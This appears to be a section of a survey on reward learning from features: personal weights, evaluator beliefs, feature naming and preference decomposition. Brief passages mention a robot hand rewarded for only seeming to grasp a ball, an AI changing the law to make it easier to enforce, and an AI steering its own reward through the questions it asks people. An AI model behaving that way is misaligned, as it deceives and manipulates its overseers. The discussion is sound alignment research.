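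The theorem comes from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), which proposes having a language model write new criteria for each prompt. The proof treats criteria and rewards as directions in a space with one dimension for each independent way that scores can vary. A set of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If the space has more than n dimensions, some reward is at right angles to all the criteria, so its covariance with each is zero. No weighted sum of the criteria then predicts that reward better than always guessing its average.

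For example, suppose a quarter of flights are both non-stop and refundable, a quarter are only non-stop, a quarter are only refundable, and a quarter are neither. A traveller gives a flight +1 if it has both properties or neither, and −1 if it has exactly one. Non-stop flights then average 0, as do flights with stops, refundable flights and non-refundable ones, so no weights on "non-stop" and "refundable" help predict this traveller's preferences.

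The theorem guarantees only that a reward like this exists. The proof constructs the reward to fit criteria that are already fixed, and the one in the example is a very odd preference. The theorem also covers only weighted sums. The two features fully determine the traveller's ratings, so a rule that checked whether the features matched would predict every rating. A weighted sum could do so too if it had a third feature, "non-stop and refundable". With three features and only four kinds of flight, a weighted sum could represent any reward, so the theorem also requires enough different outcomes. Written answers easily meet that condition.

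The claim about probability doesn't follow from the theorem, which assigns no probabilities to rewards. If someone drew a reward over 1,000 equally likely outcomes at random, with no direction favoured, three features would explain about 0.3% of its variance on average. But people's preferences aren't random in this way. Most travellers care about price, for example, so a designer can include it as a feature.

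The theorem also applies to *CARMO*. Suppose the language model writes ten criteria for each prompt and adds up the scores with fixed weights. Each of the ten scores is a fixed function of the prompt and the answer, even though the wording of the criteria changes between prompts. The method therefore has ten fixed functions and must miss some reward. Avoiding this would require adding new criteria as failures appear. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that such adaptation helps, and they say that their theorems illustrate ways to fail but don't refute fixed criteria in real settings.

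The practical case for prompt-specific criteria therefore has to rest on experimental results, such as the 2.1% improvement that Gupta and colleagues report on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge answers. The theorem shows that no finite list is safe for every possible reward, but a developer needs a list that works for the people whose preferences it represents.

### Features that come apart in new situations

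A vocabulary that works well at first can fail later. Armstrong's forum post *Reward splintering for AI design* argues that most labels stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together. For "happiness", these include smiling, feeling content and saying "I am happy" in a survey. Reward splintering happens when a reward depends on such a label and the features stop occurring together.

In the post's main example, people click a button after each conversation with an AI to say whether they were happy with it. The AI later gains a feature for smiling, which matches clicks almost perfectly in its training data. The reward could depend on either feature, but the difference doesn't matter as long as increasing one also increases the other. Once the AI encounters smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random, it has to determine which feature the reward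 was about.

Sometimes two features never conflict in the training data. The post describes a hypothetical AI that works as both a social worker and a police officer, with rewards for making people happy and for enforcing the law. If no training example involves both features, the data don't show what to do when enforcing the law would make someone unhappy.

The AI's own actions can also separate features. During training, the AI can't change the law, so "enforce the law" is a clear instruction. A more powerful AI might be able to satisfy the instruction by changing the law to make it easier to enforce.

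To detect splintering, the post suggests keeping several reward functions that fit the labelled data and checking whether they recommend different actions. Suppose one candidate reward counts clicks, another counts smiles, and both are equally plausible:

| Plan | Clicks | Smiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An AI that knew which reward was right could score 10, but the best plan for the average of the two rewards scores only 7. Not knowing which reward is right lowers the score by 3. If one plan were best under both rewards, the difference would be zero.

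When the gap is large, the AI can act conservatively and choose plan C, which does reasonably well under either reward. It can also ask people about the cases that best distinguish the candidate rewards. But according to the post, an AI that can predict how people will answer different questions could choose its own reward by choosing what to ask.

All of this depends on having both features. A program that records only clicks has one candidate reward and a gap of zero, so it would choose plan A without asking anyone.

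### Features that the evaluator judges wrongly

Sometimes the vocabulary contains the right feature, but the person giving feedback is mistaken about whether it is present. In a well-known case, evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They rewarded the apparent grasp, so training reinforced placing the hand there.

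Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed. They describe each outcome by two lists of feature values, the true ones and the ones the evaluator believes to be true. The evaluator's weights are the same for both lists. A learner that knows what the evaluator believes can infer the weights from the feedback and then apply them to the true feature values.

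One of the paper's examples uses four features of computer code: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and overlooks a vulnerability in the last one.

| Code | True features | Believed features | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0, 3, 0, 2 | 0 |
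| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |

The feedback column assumes true weights of −5, −2, 1 and 3. A learner that uses the true features would infer a weight of zero for vulnerabilities, because code 4 gets the same feedback as harmless valid code. A learner that uses the believed features gets the other three weights right and finds that the feedback doesn't determine the weight for vulnerabilities. It might still pick a reward that favours vulnerabilities, but it can tell that it needs more evidence.

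Lang and Forré show that one more example lets the learner infer all four weights correctly, despite the evaluator's mistake about code 4. In this example, the evaluator notices the code's vulnerability and gives feedback of −5 + 3 = −2. The learner that uses the true features would now have two identical pieces of code with feedback of 3 and −2, and its best compromise would be a weight of −2.5.

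This method requires knowing the features the evaluator uses, which is rarely possible. Lang and Forré therefore give two conditions under which a richer set of features can replace the evaluator's own.

The richer model must cover the evaluator's model, meaning that for any weights the evaluator might have, some weights in the richer model give the same true values and the same feedback. This holds whenever the same fixed set of weighted sums converts the richer features into the evaluator's features and the model's estimates of the evaluator's beliefs into their actual beliefs.

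For example, a traveller might think only about how tiring a flight is, measured as hours plus four times the number of stops. A vocabulary with hours and stops can express this preference, because a weight of −0.5 on tiredness is the same as weights of −0.5 on hours and −2 on stops. If the traveller overlooks a stop in the small print, the model has to record that they believed there were no stops, and the same formula then gives the tiredness they expected.

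The richer model must also be complete, meaning that all weights that fit the feedback imply the same true value for any given outcome. If the richer model is complete and covers the evaluator's model, any weights that fit the feedback give the right values, even if the learner never finds out which features the evaluator uses.

Adding features makes it easier to cover the evaluator's model, but Lang and Forré proved that a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. For example, if every stop in the data comes with two extra hours, we can still infer the single weight on tiredness, but not separate weights on hours and stops.

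Knowing something about the reward in advance can help. In another of their examples, a robot hand on a two-by-two grid has to press a button, and some mirror-image positions look the same to an evaluator watching from below. A detailed vocabulary distinguishes all 80 combinations of position and action. If the reward is allowed to treat mirror images differently, adding 1 for pressing in one position and subtracting 1 for pressing in its mirror image doesn't change any feedback. Requiring the reward to treat mirror images alike, and to depend only on presses, removes this ambiguity.

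Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal features of a large AI model. They give reasons to think this could work but haven't tested it.

### How many features to include

For ordinary predictions, we can estimate whether a feature is worth adding by comparing the error from including it with the error from leaving it out. By the rough calculation in the previous section, including a feature adds about 4/n to the average squared error after n close choices. Leaving it out adds its squared weight times the average squared difference in the feature that the other features can't account for.

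Suppose the number of stops differs by one in a tenth of all pairs, independently of the other features. If its weight is −2, leaving it out adds (−2)² × 0.1 = 0.4 to the squared error, so including it helps after about 10 choices. Leaving out a feature that has a weight of 0.1 and differs by one in every pair adds only 0.01, so including it helps only after about 400 choices.

Irrelevant features also become a problem as the vocabulary grows, because some will correlate with the choices by chance. With 200 comparisons, about 5% of irrelevant features will have a correlation stronger than 0.14, positive or negative. That is probably one or none out of 10 features, but about 200 out of 4,096. A learner may give these features weight, and a program optimising the reward may then pursue them.

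Gupta and colleagues claim to prove that a model using only relevant criteria always predicts better than one with the same number of criteria, some of them spurious, but this is false as stated. For example, one criterion with a correlation of 0.9 with the reward and one useless criterion explain 81% of the variance in the reward, while two independent criteria with correlations of 0.2 explain only 8%. With unlimited data, the useless criterion would get a weight of zero and do no harm. Spurious criteria can do harm when data is limited, or when they tracked quality in the training data but later stop doing so.

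Weighing a feature's benefits against its drawbacks can also undervalue the feature when a program will search for the best outcome. If flights with more stops always take longer in the data, a feature for stops appears to add nothing, but a program without it will wrongly reject long non-stop flights. The more freely a program can search, the stronger the case for including features that look redundant and collecting choices that distinguish their effects.

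## Features that people name

A traveller who picks a flight can often say why. The choice alone doesn't show the reason, so asking for it gives a learner extra evidence about which features belong in the vocabulary and what they mean.

### Asking for the reason as well as the choice

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a mushroom-foraging game. Its method adds two kinds of question to the usual "which mushroom is better?"

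The first asks about one feature at a time, for example whether the person prefers the size of mushroom A or mushroom B. The reward model scores each feature separately, then combines the scores with weights. Training minimises

(1 − β) × misfit on whole mushrooms + β × misfit on single features

where both misfits come from the Bradley-Terry formula and β sets the balance between them. A value of 0.5 worked best. The single-feature answers teach the model which smell or colour is better. How much smell counts against colour still has to come from comparisons of whole mushrooms.

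The second question is which features mattered for the choice. The method treats any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant and creates new data by swapping its values between the two options. For example, suppose each mushroom has two features, and a person prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The method adds a made-up comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). If someone names one feature out of six and the mushrooms differ on all of them, the swaps turn one comparison into 32.

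In a linear model, these swaps push the weights of unmentioned features towards zero. A comparison and its swapped copy differ only in the sign of the unmentioned feature's contribution. Any weight that makes one more likely makes the other less likely, and the model fits the pair best when the weight is zero.

This goes wrong if people mention only what tipped the decision. Suppose the traveller picks flight B ($500, 4 hours, non-stop) over flight A ($300, 6 hours, one stop) "because it's non-stop". One of the swaps exchanges only the durations, which produces a label that the traveller prefers a 6-hour non-stop flight for $500 to a 4-hour flight with one stop for $300. Under the traveller's true weights, the rewards are −8 and −7, so the made-up label is wrong. Peng and colleagues chose a cautious version of the method that swaps only values from the pair itself, but it also fails on this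 example.

In the first experiment, mushrooms had six features with three possible values each. Two of the true reward functions used all six features, two used three, and two used one. Simulated people answered without mistakes and named exactly the relevant features. Each addition helped, particularly when there were few comparisons, and using both worked best. The gain was largest when few features mattered, as expected, because the method sets the weights of unnamed features to zero.

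The second experiment used real descriptions from Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game, such as a request for the fewest stops. For each description, GPT-4 listed which of eight features were relevant. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned a more accurate reward than learning from ordinary comparisons did, and it needed fewer comparisons.

Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people, 12 for each of three question types, and asked each person 30 questions about mushrooms. The full set of questions again produced the best reward models. People who answered the full set didn't take significantly longer than people who only compared mushrooms, and weren't significantly more frustrated. Those who answered the single-feature questions without describing what mattered did take longer and were more frustrated. This is odd, because the full set contains those same questions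 and more. With 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

The researchers gave participants reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants weren't reporting their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can explain choices when they know the weights, but travellers don't usually have explicit weights for their own preferences.

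Some preferences have no reasons of this kind. Peng and colleagues describe a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no preferences about bounciness, colour or size. Asking about those features would produce only noise. A learner could add the feature "is a football", but this would only record the one preference and wouldn't help predict preferences about other balls. Swapping also requires features that can be exchanged without changing anything else, which is hard to do with the toxicity of two texts.

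### Teaching what a feature means

Naming a feature doesn't help a robot that can't measure it. In Bobu and colleagues' method, a person teaches the robot "distance from the laptop" by guiding its arm away from the laptop. Much of the method's efficiency comes from the number of comparisons in each movement. An average movement has 31 recorded positions, and the feature should be stronger at each position than at every later one. This gives 465 ordered pairs per movement, so a person can produce 4,650 pairs with ten movements, although the pairs overlap and give much less information than 4,650 separate judgements.

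A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. A second term in the training loss makes all movements start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Four movements were enough to teach distance from the table or the laptop. A feature that discouraged passing over or between two objects needed more.

When the network received both the positions and the orientations of the robot's parts, it picked up accidental correlations, so the researchers gave it only the kind of information each feature needed. In a simulator, the features taught by 12 novices had errors much closer to those of features taught by an expert than to those of an untrained network, but all the novices had technical backgrounds.

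A robot can also use this method when it detects that a correction fits none of its features. It asks the person to teach the missing feature, adds it with a weight of zero, and then learns the weight from the original correction. In Bobu and colleagues' earlier work, a robot could detect such a correction but could only respond by learning less from it.

Movements work well for distances but less well for features that change with context. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* uses comparisons instead. A person sees two situations and picks the one that better respects a single named feature, ignoring everything else. They can also answer that the two are equivalent, and the robot learns from this what the feature should not depend on. Since the robot learns each feature separately, the person can skip these questions for features that never change with context.

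### Letting a language model suggest the feature

People may not think of every relevant feature, and teaching each one takes time. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, gave the job of naming features to a language model, GPT-4o. Their method, ALGAE, starts with an incomplete list of features and repeats a cycle:

1. Fit weights to the demonstrations using the current features, and compute the path that the resulting reward favours.
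2. Show the language model this path and a person's demonstration, and ask for one feature that explains the difference.
3. Have the language model write code that measures the feature, add it to the list, and fit the weights again.

The cycle ends when the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. The table gives the robot's average scores on new goals, from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. The averages cover three tasks on a small grid and four with a simulated robot arm.

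| Method | Grid | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Language model lists all features at once, weights learned | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Language model chooses features and weights | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Random path | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Learning from the raw state was no better than chance with so few demonstrations. A language model that listed features without information about the robot's mistakes did better, but it tended to include many irrelevant ones. For a real four-legged robot in a cluttered room, for example, it included the distance to every object. ALGAE avoids this by adding a feature only to explain a specific error. But it wasn't better on every task. When the arm had to keep away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model that chose both features and weights scored 0.67.

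In the experiments, the program used the true features to decide whether the robot's path was close enough to stop. ALGAE wouldn't have this help in practice, where a person watching the robot would have to make that judgement. The method also depends on a language model being able to suggest what the person wants. The model could easily suggest keeping coffee away from a laptop, but it would be less likely to suggest a private habit or an unusual taste.

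### From objectives to measurable variables

In Shi and Knox's method, people choose the features before the learner sees any behaviour. The designer lists everything the task should achieve and asks why each item matters, repeating the question until the answers are goals in themselves. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both matter because they save time, while "avoid tolls" matters because it saves money. This guards against rewarding a means as if it were an end. A car rewarded for avoiding traffic might take a detour slower than the traffic.

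The designer then has the harder task of finding something measurable for each goal, such as trip duration in seconds for time. In their example, peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) stands in for collisions, so a car would lose reward for braking hard to avoid one. If a measure is easy to game, they suggest using several, chosen so that doing well on all of them requires coming close to the real goal.

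The resulting list usually contains overlapping variables. To shorten it, the designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable is covered if the reward includes it, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest selection that covers every variable the designer wants to account for.

Suppose a flight's duration depends only on its distance and its number of stops, with each stop adding two hours. If the reward includes distance and stops, the rule allows duration to be dropped. This loses no information, because duration's weight of −0.5 per hour can move to its causes, distance and stops. The weight on stops would go from −2 to −3, and distance would get a negative weight. The rule doesn't allow stops to be dropped, even if duration is kept, because stops have no causes in the diagram. It therefore prevents the error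 that made a booking program reject long non-stop flights.

Shi and Knox's workflow succeeds only if the diagram is complete and each effect is a weighted sum of its causes. If some flights have a nine-hour layover, the diagram leaves out a cause of duration, and a reward based on distance and stops would ignore the wait. If an effect isn't a weighted sum of its causes, no weights on the causes can reproduce it. They present the workflow without experiments, so we don't know how well designers would do with it.

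### Human values as features

Some researchers use broad human values, such as benevolence or achievement, as features. People readily agree on these words because each can mean many things. A learner therefore has to learn what "safety" means in a particular setting before it can learn how much safety matters.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that a society largely agrees on what each value means but that its members weigh the values differently. Their algorithm learns one scoring function per value, shared by everyone, and one set of weights for each group of like-minded people.

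For each pair of behaviours, a person says which is better aligned with each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their overall preferences, then adjusts the weights and scoring functions. It repeats this while collecting new comparisons of the behaviour it is learning to produce, because a reward fitted to a fixed set of examples may become unreliable once a program optimises it.

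The tests used simulated agents in place of people. In a firefighting task, 15 agents weighed professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives no matter what. In a driving task, 28 agents weighed achievement, safety and comfort. The figures show how often the learned scores agreed with the agents on new comparisons.

| Task | Overall preference | Individual values |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | 97% | Professionalism 97%, proximity 95% |
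| Driving | 91% | Achievement 89%, safety 88%, comfort 75% |

An earlier version of the algorithm that didn't ask new questions reached only 92% and 77% on overall preferences. Its learned rewards also led to incompetent behaviour in both tasks.

The algorithm predicted overall preferences well, but its predictions about comfort were wrong a quarter of the time. Questions about single values are needed to catch such errors. A developer who checked only overall preferences could believe that the algorithm was accurate about comfort too, and might then rely on it for a passenger who cared mostly about comfort.

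The approach needs many answers: the driving task began with 100 comparisons per agent for each of the three values and another 100 for overall preference, a total of 11,200 before any new queries. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications would need fewer questions. The simulation also assumed that everyone means the same thing by each value. The researchers cite medicine as a field with near-consensus, but people who argue about fairness often disagree about what it is as well as how much it matters. An algorithm with one shared scoring function would have to treat part of that disagreement as a difference in weights or as error.

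### How a list of features changes the weights

Asking people directly how important each feature is would take less work than inferring the weights from their choices. Decision analysts have done this for decades, and they have found that people's answers depend on how the list is divided into features.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight attributes that described three objectives. The objectives stayed the same, but the number of attributes describing them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several ways of asking for the weights, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

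One explanation, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, is that people start by weighting every feature equally and then adjust too little. Suppose a traveller's true weights are 60% for price and 40% for convenience, but they move only halfway from equal weights to the true ones. With these two features, they give convenience 45%. If convenience is split into duration and number of stops, they start from a third for each feature and give the two parts of convenience 53% in total. Convenience now seems to matter more than price, although the traveller's true weights are the same.

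Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, objected that group averages can't show that individuals are biased. If half of a group consistently gives convenience 40% and the other half answers at random, the random answers average 50% with two attributes and 67% with three. The group's average then rises from 45% to 53%, as in the previous example, yet nobody starts from an equal division and adjusts too little. Comparing answers from the same person avoids this problem. The same study of equal starting weights made this comparison with employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes both in a flat list and in a hierarchy. Their answers fitted the explanation that people adjust too little.

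Stated weights can also mislead if people don't adjust them to the range of options. Decision analysts usually define a feature's weight as the importance of going from its worst to its best value on offer, so the weight should grow with that range. If fares run from $300 to $500 and flights have at most one stop, our traveller should give price and stops equal weight, because $200 and one stop each change the reward by 2. If fares run from $300 to $900, price should get three times the weight of stops. A traveller who still calls them equally important implies that avoiding a stop is worth $600 rather than $200.

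In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights to the attributes' ranges less than they should have, though a regression procedure reduced the error compared with asking for ratios directly. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that direct ratings of importance didn't respond to the range at all.

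These findings favour inferring weights from whole choices, as most of the methods above do. But the layout of a choice can have a similar effect. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, showed people gambles in a table and split one of the possible events into separate entries. The split left the gambles unchanged but made people about 19.5 percentage points more likely to choose the option that did better in that event. Further splits added less. If a feature list works the same way, showing raters three lines about style and one about accuracy could shift their overall choices towards style.

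### What people miss when they compare whole outcomes

Whole choices have the opposite problem when people overlook differences that matter to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, modifies the Bradley-Terry model to allow for this:

log-odds of choosing x over y = η + β × (r(x) − r(y))

Here r is the reward the person would assign after careful thought, β is how much of the difference in r they notice with limited attention, and η covers influences such as the order of the options. Both β and η can change from one pair to the next.

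An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error few raters notice. The standard model always treats the answers as equally good. More votes don't correct this, because they only measure the same split more precisely. Even if the learner knows how attentive people are, identifying the better answer takes about 100 times as many votes when attention falls to a tenth.

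Uneven attention can also produce the wrong ranking when most people choose correctly in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair | True difference | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's advantages are hard to see. A standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large majority over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

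No single set of scores can reproduce these percentages. In log-odds, A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2, so A should lead C by 2.4, but the actual lead is 0.4. Splitting the score into attributes wouldn't change this if the attributes still added up to one number for each option.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance. The excess was statistically significant but small. Limited attention may not be the cause, because the votes combine many people and prompts, and pooling different tastes can produce the same pattern. Counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the result.

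Response times could help distinguish a close call from a hidden difference. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, more than the choice itself, which gave almost none. Participants also varied sixfold in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference. However, this task had a correct answer that people could see, and someone who never notices an error in a text may answer quickly.

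Asking about a single feature is a more direct remedy. A reviewer asked which program is more secure will look for security flaws that they might miss if asked which is better. The answer can supply the value of the security feature before the reviewer makes an overall choice, though it doesn't give that feature a weight.

The choice model in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) accounts for how much attention a person pays to each feature. For each question, the robot assigns every feature a number for how much it influences the answer. A zero removes the feature from the calculation, so the choice provides no evidence about its weight. If the traveller who picked the non-stop flight considered only stops, their choice would not change the weights on price and duration, whereas Peng and colleagues' swaps would push both towards zero.

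The robot sets these numbers before asking, based on what it expects the person to notice, and a wrong guess distorts the weights it infers. Suppose the robot assumes that the traveller considers only stops, but the traveller considers everything and chooses flight B over flight A 73% of the time. Flight B's higher price has weakened the traveller's preference for it, but the robot would attribute that weaker preference to stops alone and infer a weight of −1 for a stop instead of −2.

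## Features extracted from preference data

A learner can also extract features from the comparisons, so nobody has to name them. Higuchi and colleagues' analysis suggests that this takes many comparisons, but a developer with a large group of raters has to do it only once. Each later user supplies only enough comparisons to fit a set of weights on those features.

### Shared features, personal weights

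Ordinary reward models average over the people who supplied the data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users, while picking at random in those proportions disappoints each user about half the time. A system that adapted to each user's preference could satisfy them all.

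Their Reward Feature Model (RFM) gives person h the reward

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ1(x, y) + ... + w_hd φd(x, y)

for answer y to prompt x. A neural network computes the features φ1 to φd, which everyone shares, and each person has their own weights. The training data are ordinary comparisons with an anonymous label for the rater who made each one. Training fits the network and all the raters' weights together, using the Bradley-Terry formula. When a new person arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only the d weights to that person's comparisons. This is the same problem as fitting a traveller's weights on price, duration and stops, and it has no local minima in which a fitting procedure could get stuck.

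Barreto and colleagues also analyse how well results on the raters carry over to everyone else. Suppose m randomly drawn raters each judge n pairs. For a model chosen in advance, the gap between its average loss on these data and its average loss over the whole population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is the misfit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A is how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same person, and B is how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per rater reduce A/n but don't affect B, because more data about the same 60 people doesn't show how the rest of the population differs from them. More raters reduce the whole bound, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. The table uses A = B = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

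| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 0.105 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.102 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.037 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.028 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each rater supplies only one. But one comparison is far too little data to fit a rater's personal weights. To cover new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, so each rater also has to supply a small set of comparisons for that purpose.

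Personal weights have a drawback in a second bound, which applies to the model that training selects. In this bound, g also grows with the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model the developer allows. If everyone has the same preferences, the best personal model predicts no better than the best shared one, but the bound is worse because the developer has to search a larger set of models. The personal model may then need more data to do equally well. If people disagree, the best personal model has a lower loss, which can easily be worth the extra data.

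### How well personal weights work

Barreto and colleagues tested RFM on about 61,000 pairs of answers with simulated raters. They defined 13 features that a program can measure, such as an answer's length, share of adverbs and share of words that also appear in the prompt. Each rater had a 70% chance of liking each feature and otherwise disliked it, and always chose the answer with the higher total score. RFM wasn't given these features. It learned 32 of its own from 60 raters, and the researchers then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 new simulated raters.

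| Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model, which needs no data from the new person, was right 62.6% of the time. The personal model was therefore worse for people who had made five comparisons or fewer, even though people disagreed a lot with one another. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of the simulation's 8,192 possible people, so it makes sense that accuracy kept rising after ten.

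The features mattered as much as the personal weights. When the researchers used the ordinary model's 1,024 features and refitted the last layer for each person with ten comparisons, accuracy was only 62.9%. Ordinary training does little to make a model represent a feature that some raters like and others dislike, because their preferences partly cancel out. RFM can represent the feature and give it a positive weight for some people and a negative weight for others.

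These simulated people fit RFM's assumption that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared features. For a more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as raters, 8 on one dataset and 10 on another, and held out one model at a time as the new user. RFM matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. But the researchers had first removed every example where two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, because the raters agreed so often that distinguishing them might have been unnecessary. The result is evidence that personal weights help where people disagree, but it doesn't show that people disagree often enough to justify using them.

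### Principal components of preference differences

RFM requires a record of which rater made each comparison, and many datasets don't have one. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for features without using rater identities. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, starts from a network that represents each answer as a list of 2,048 or more numbers. For each of 550,000 comparisons, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's list. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction serves as a feature. For a new user, the method weights each direction by how well it predicts a few of that user's choices.

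Luo and colleagues justify this with an approximate argument that fitting a reward model and running PCA favour the same directions. The argument doesn't work. It first subtracts the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, discarding the most direct evidence of what people prefer. It then relies on a constant whose value it leaves unspecified. The constant is −1/4, and with that value the only solution gives every direction a weight of zero.

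PCA uses squares and products of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, and these stay the same if the two answers are swapped. The components therefore describe how answers differ and hardly depend on which ones people preferred. They can still be useful features because the weights come from the new user's choices.

Luo and colleagues tested this on five criteria, including humour and scientific rigour, using five comparisons per criterion to set the weights. They also tried two kinds of random direction in place of the components, and the table shows the better of the two.

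| Features | Small model (Gemma) | Larger model (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of weights for all criteria | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, reweighted | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| 100 principal components, reweighted | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The components did best with both models. With the smaller model, however, random directions achieved 72% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from reweighting and not from the choice of directions. The components also didn't match the criteria one to one. In the smaller model, one component was the best predictor of both humour and user-friendliness, and another was the best predictor of both storytelling and linguistic creativity.

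### What explained variance says about values

PCA also gives the share of variance that each component explains. Variance measures how much the answers differ, not how much people care about the differences, so human values could have many dimensions even if a few components explained most of the variance.

Suppose the prices of a list of flights have a standard deviation of $100, their durations have a standard deviation of 2 hours, and the two are unrelated. Price explains 99.96% of the variance if we record it in dollars, but 20% if we record it in hundreds of dollars. Yet the two features matter equally to a traveller with weights of −1 per $100 and −0.5 per hour, because a typical difference in either changes the reward by 1.

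The result also depends on which answers are in the dataset. If every answer is honest, honesty explains none of the variance, however much people value it. But all the components together span the network's representation, so a weighted sum of them can express any reward that a linear layer on that network can. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving after about 100 components, and suggest that the most meaningful directions come first. However, the learner had only 5 to 15 comparisons per criterion, so it could hardly have used many more components.

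### Finding features and giving them names

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a list of numbers as a combination of learned directions. It can use only a few directions for each list, which encourages each direction to stand for something specific.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder to each of seven preference datasets. They used an OpenAI model to turn every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers and took the difference between the two answers in each pair. The autoencoder described these differences with 32 features, using about four for each pair. To name a feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the answers. A second language model then used only the name to judge which answer in each of 300 other pairs fitted it better. The researchers kept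 the name if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. The test is fairly lenient, because with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. Movva and colleagues treat the feature names as a starting point and recommend reading examples before relying on a name.

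They next measured how well the features predicted people's choices, using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For comparison, they trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset. The last column shows the 32 features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | 32 features | Ordinary reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
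| LMArena (votes by chatbot users) | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (answers written to differ in values) | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (upvotes) | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average is 67%. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of what the text representations can predict. These results leave out questions with objectively correct answers, such as questions in mathematics and coding, where a short list of stylistic features would probably do much worse. The figure for HH-RLHF may also be low because the features describe only the answers, not the prompt.

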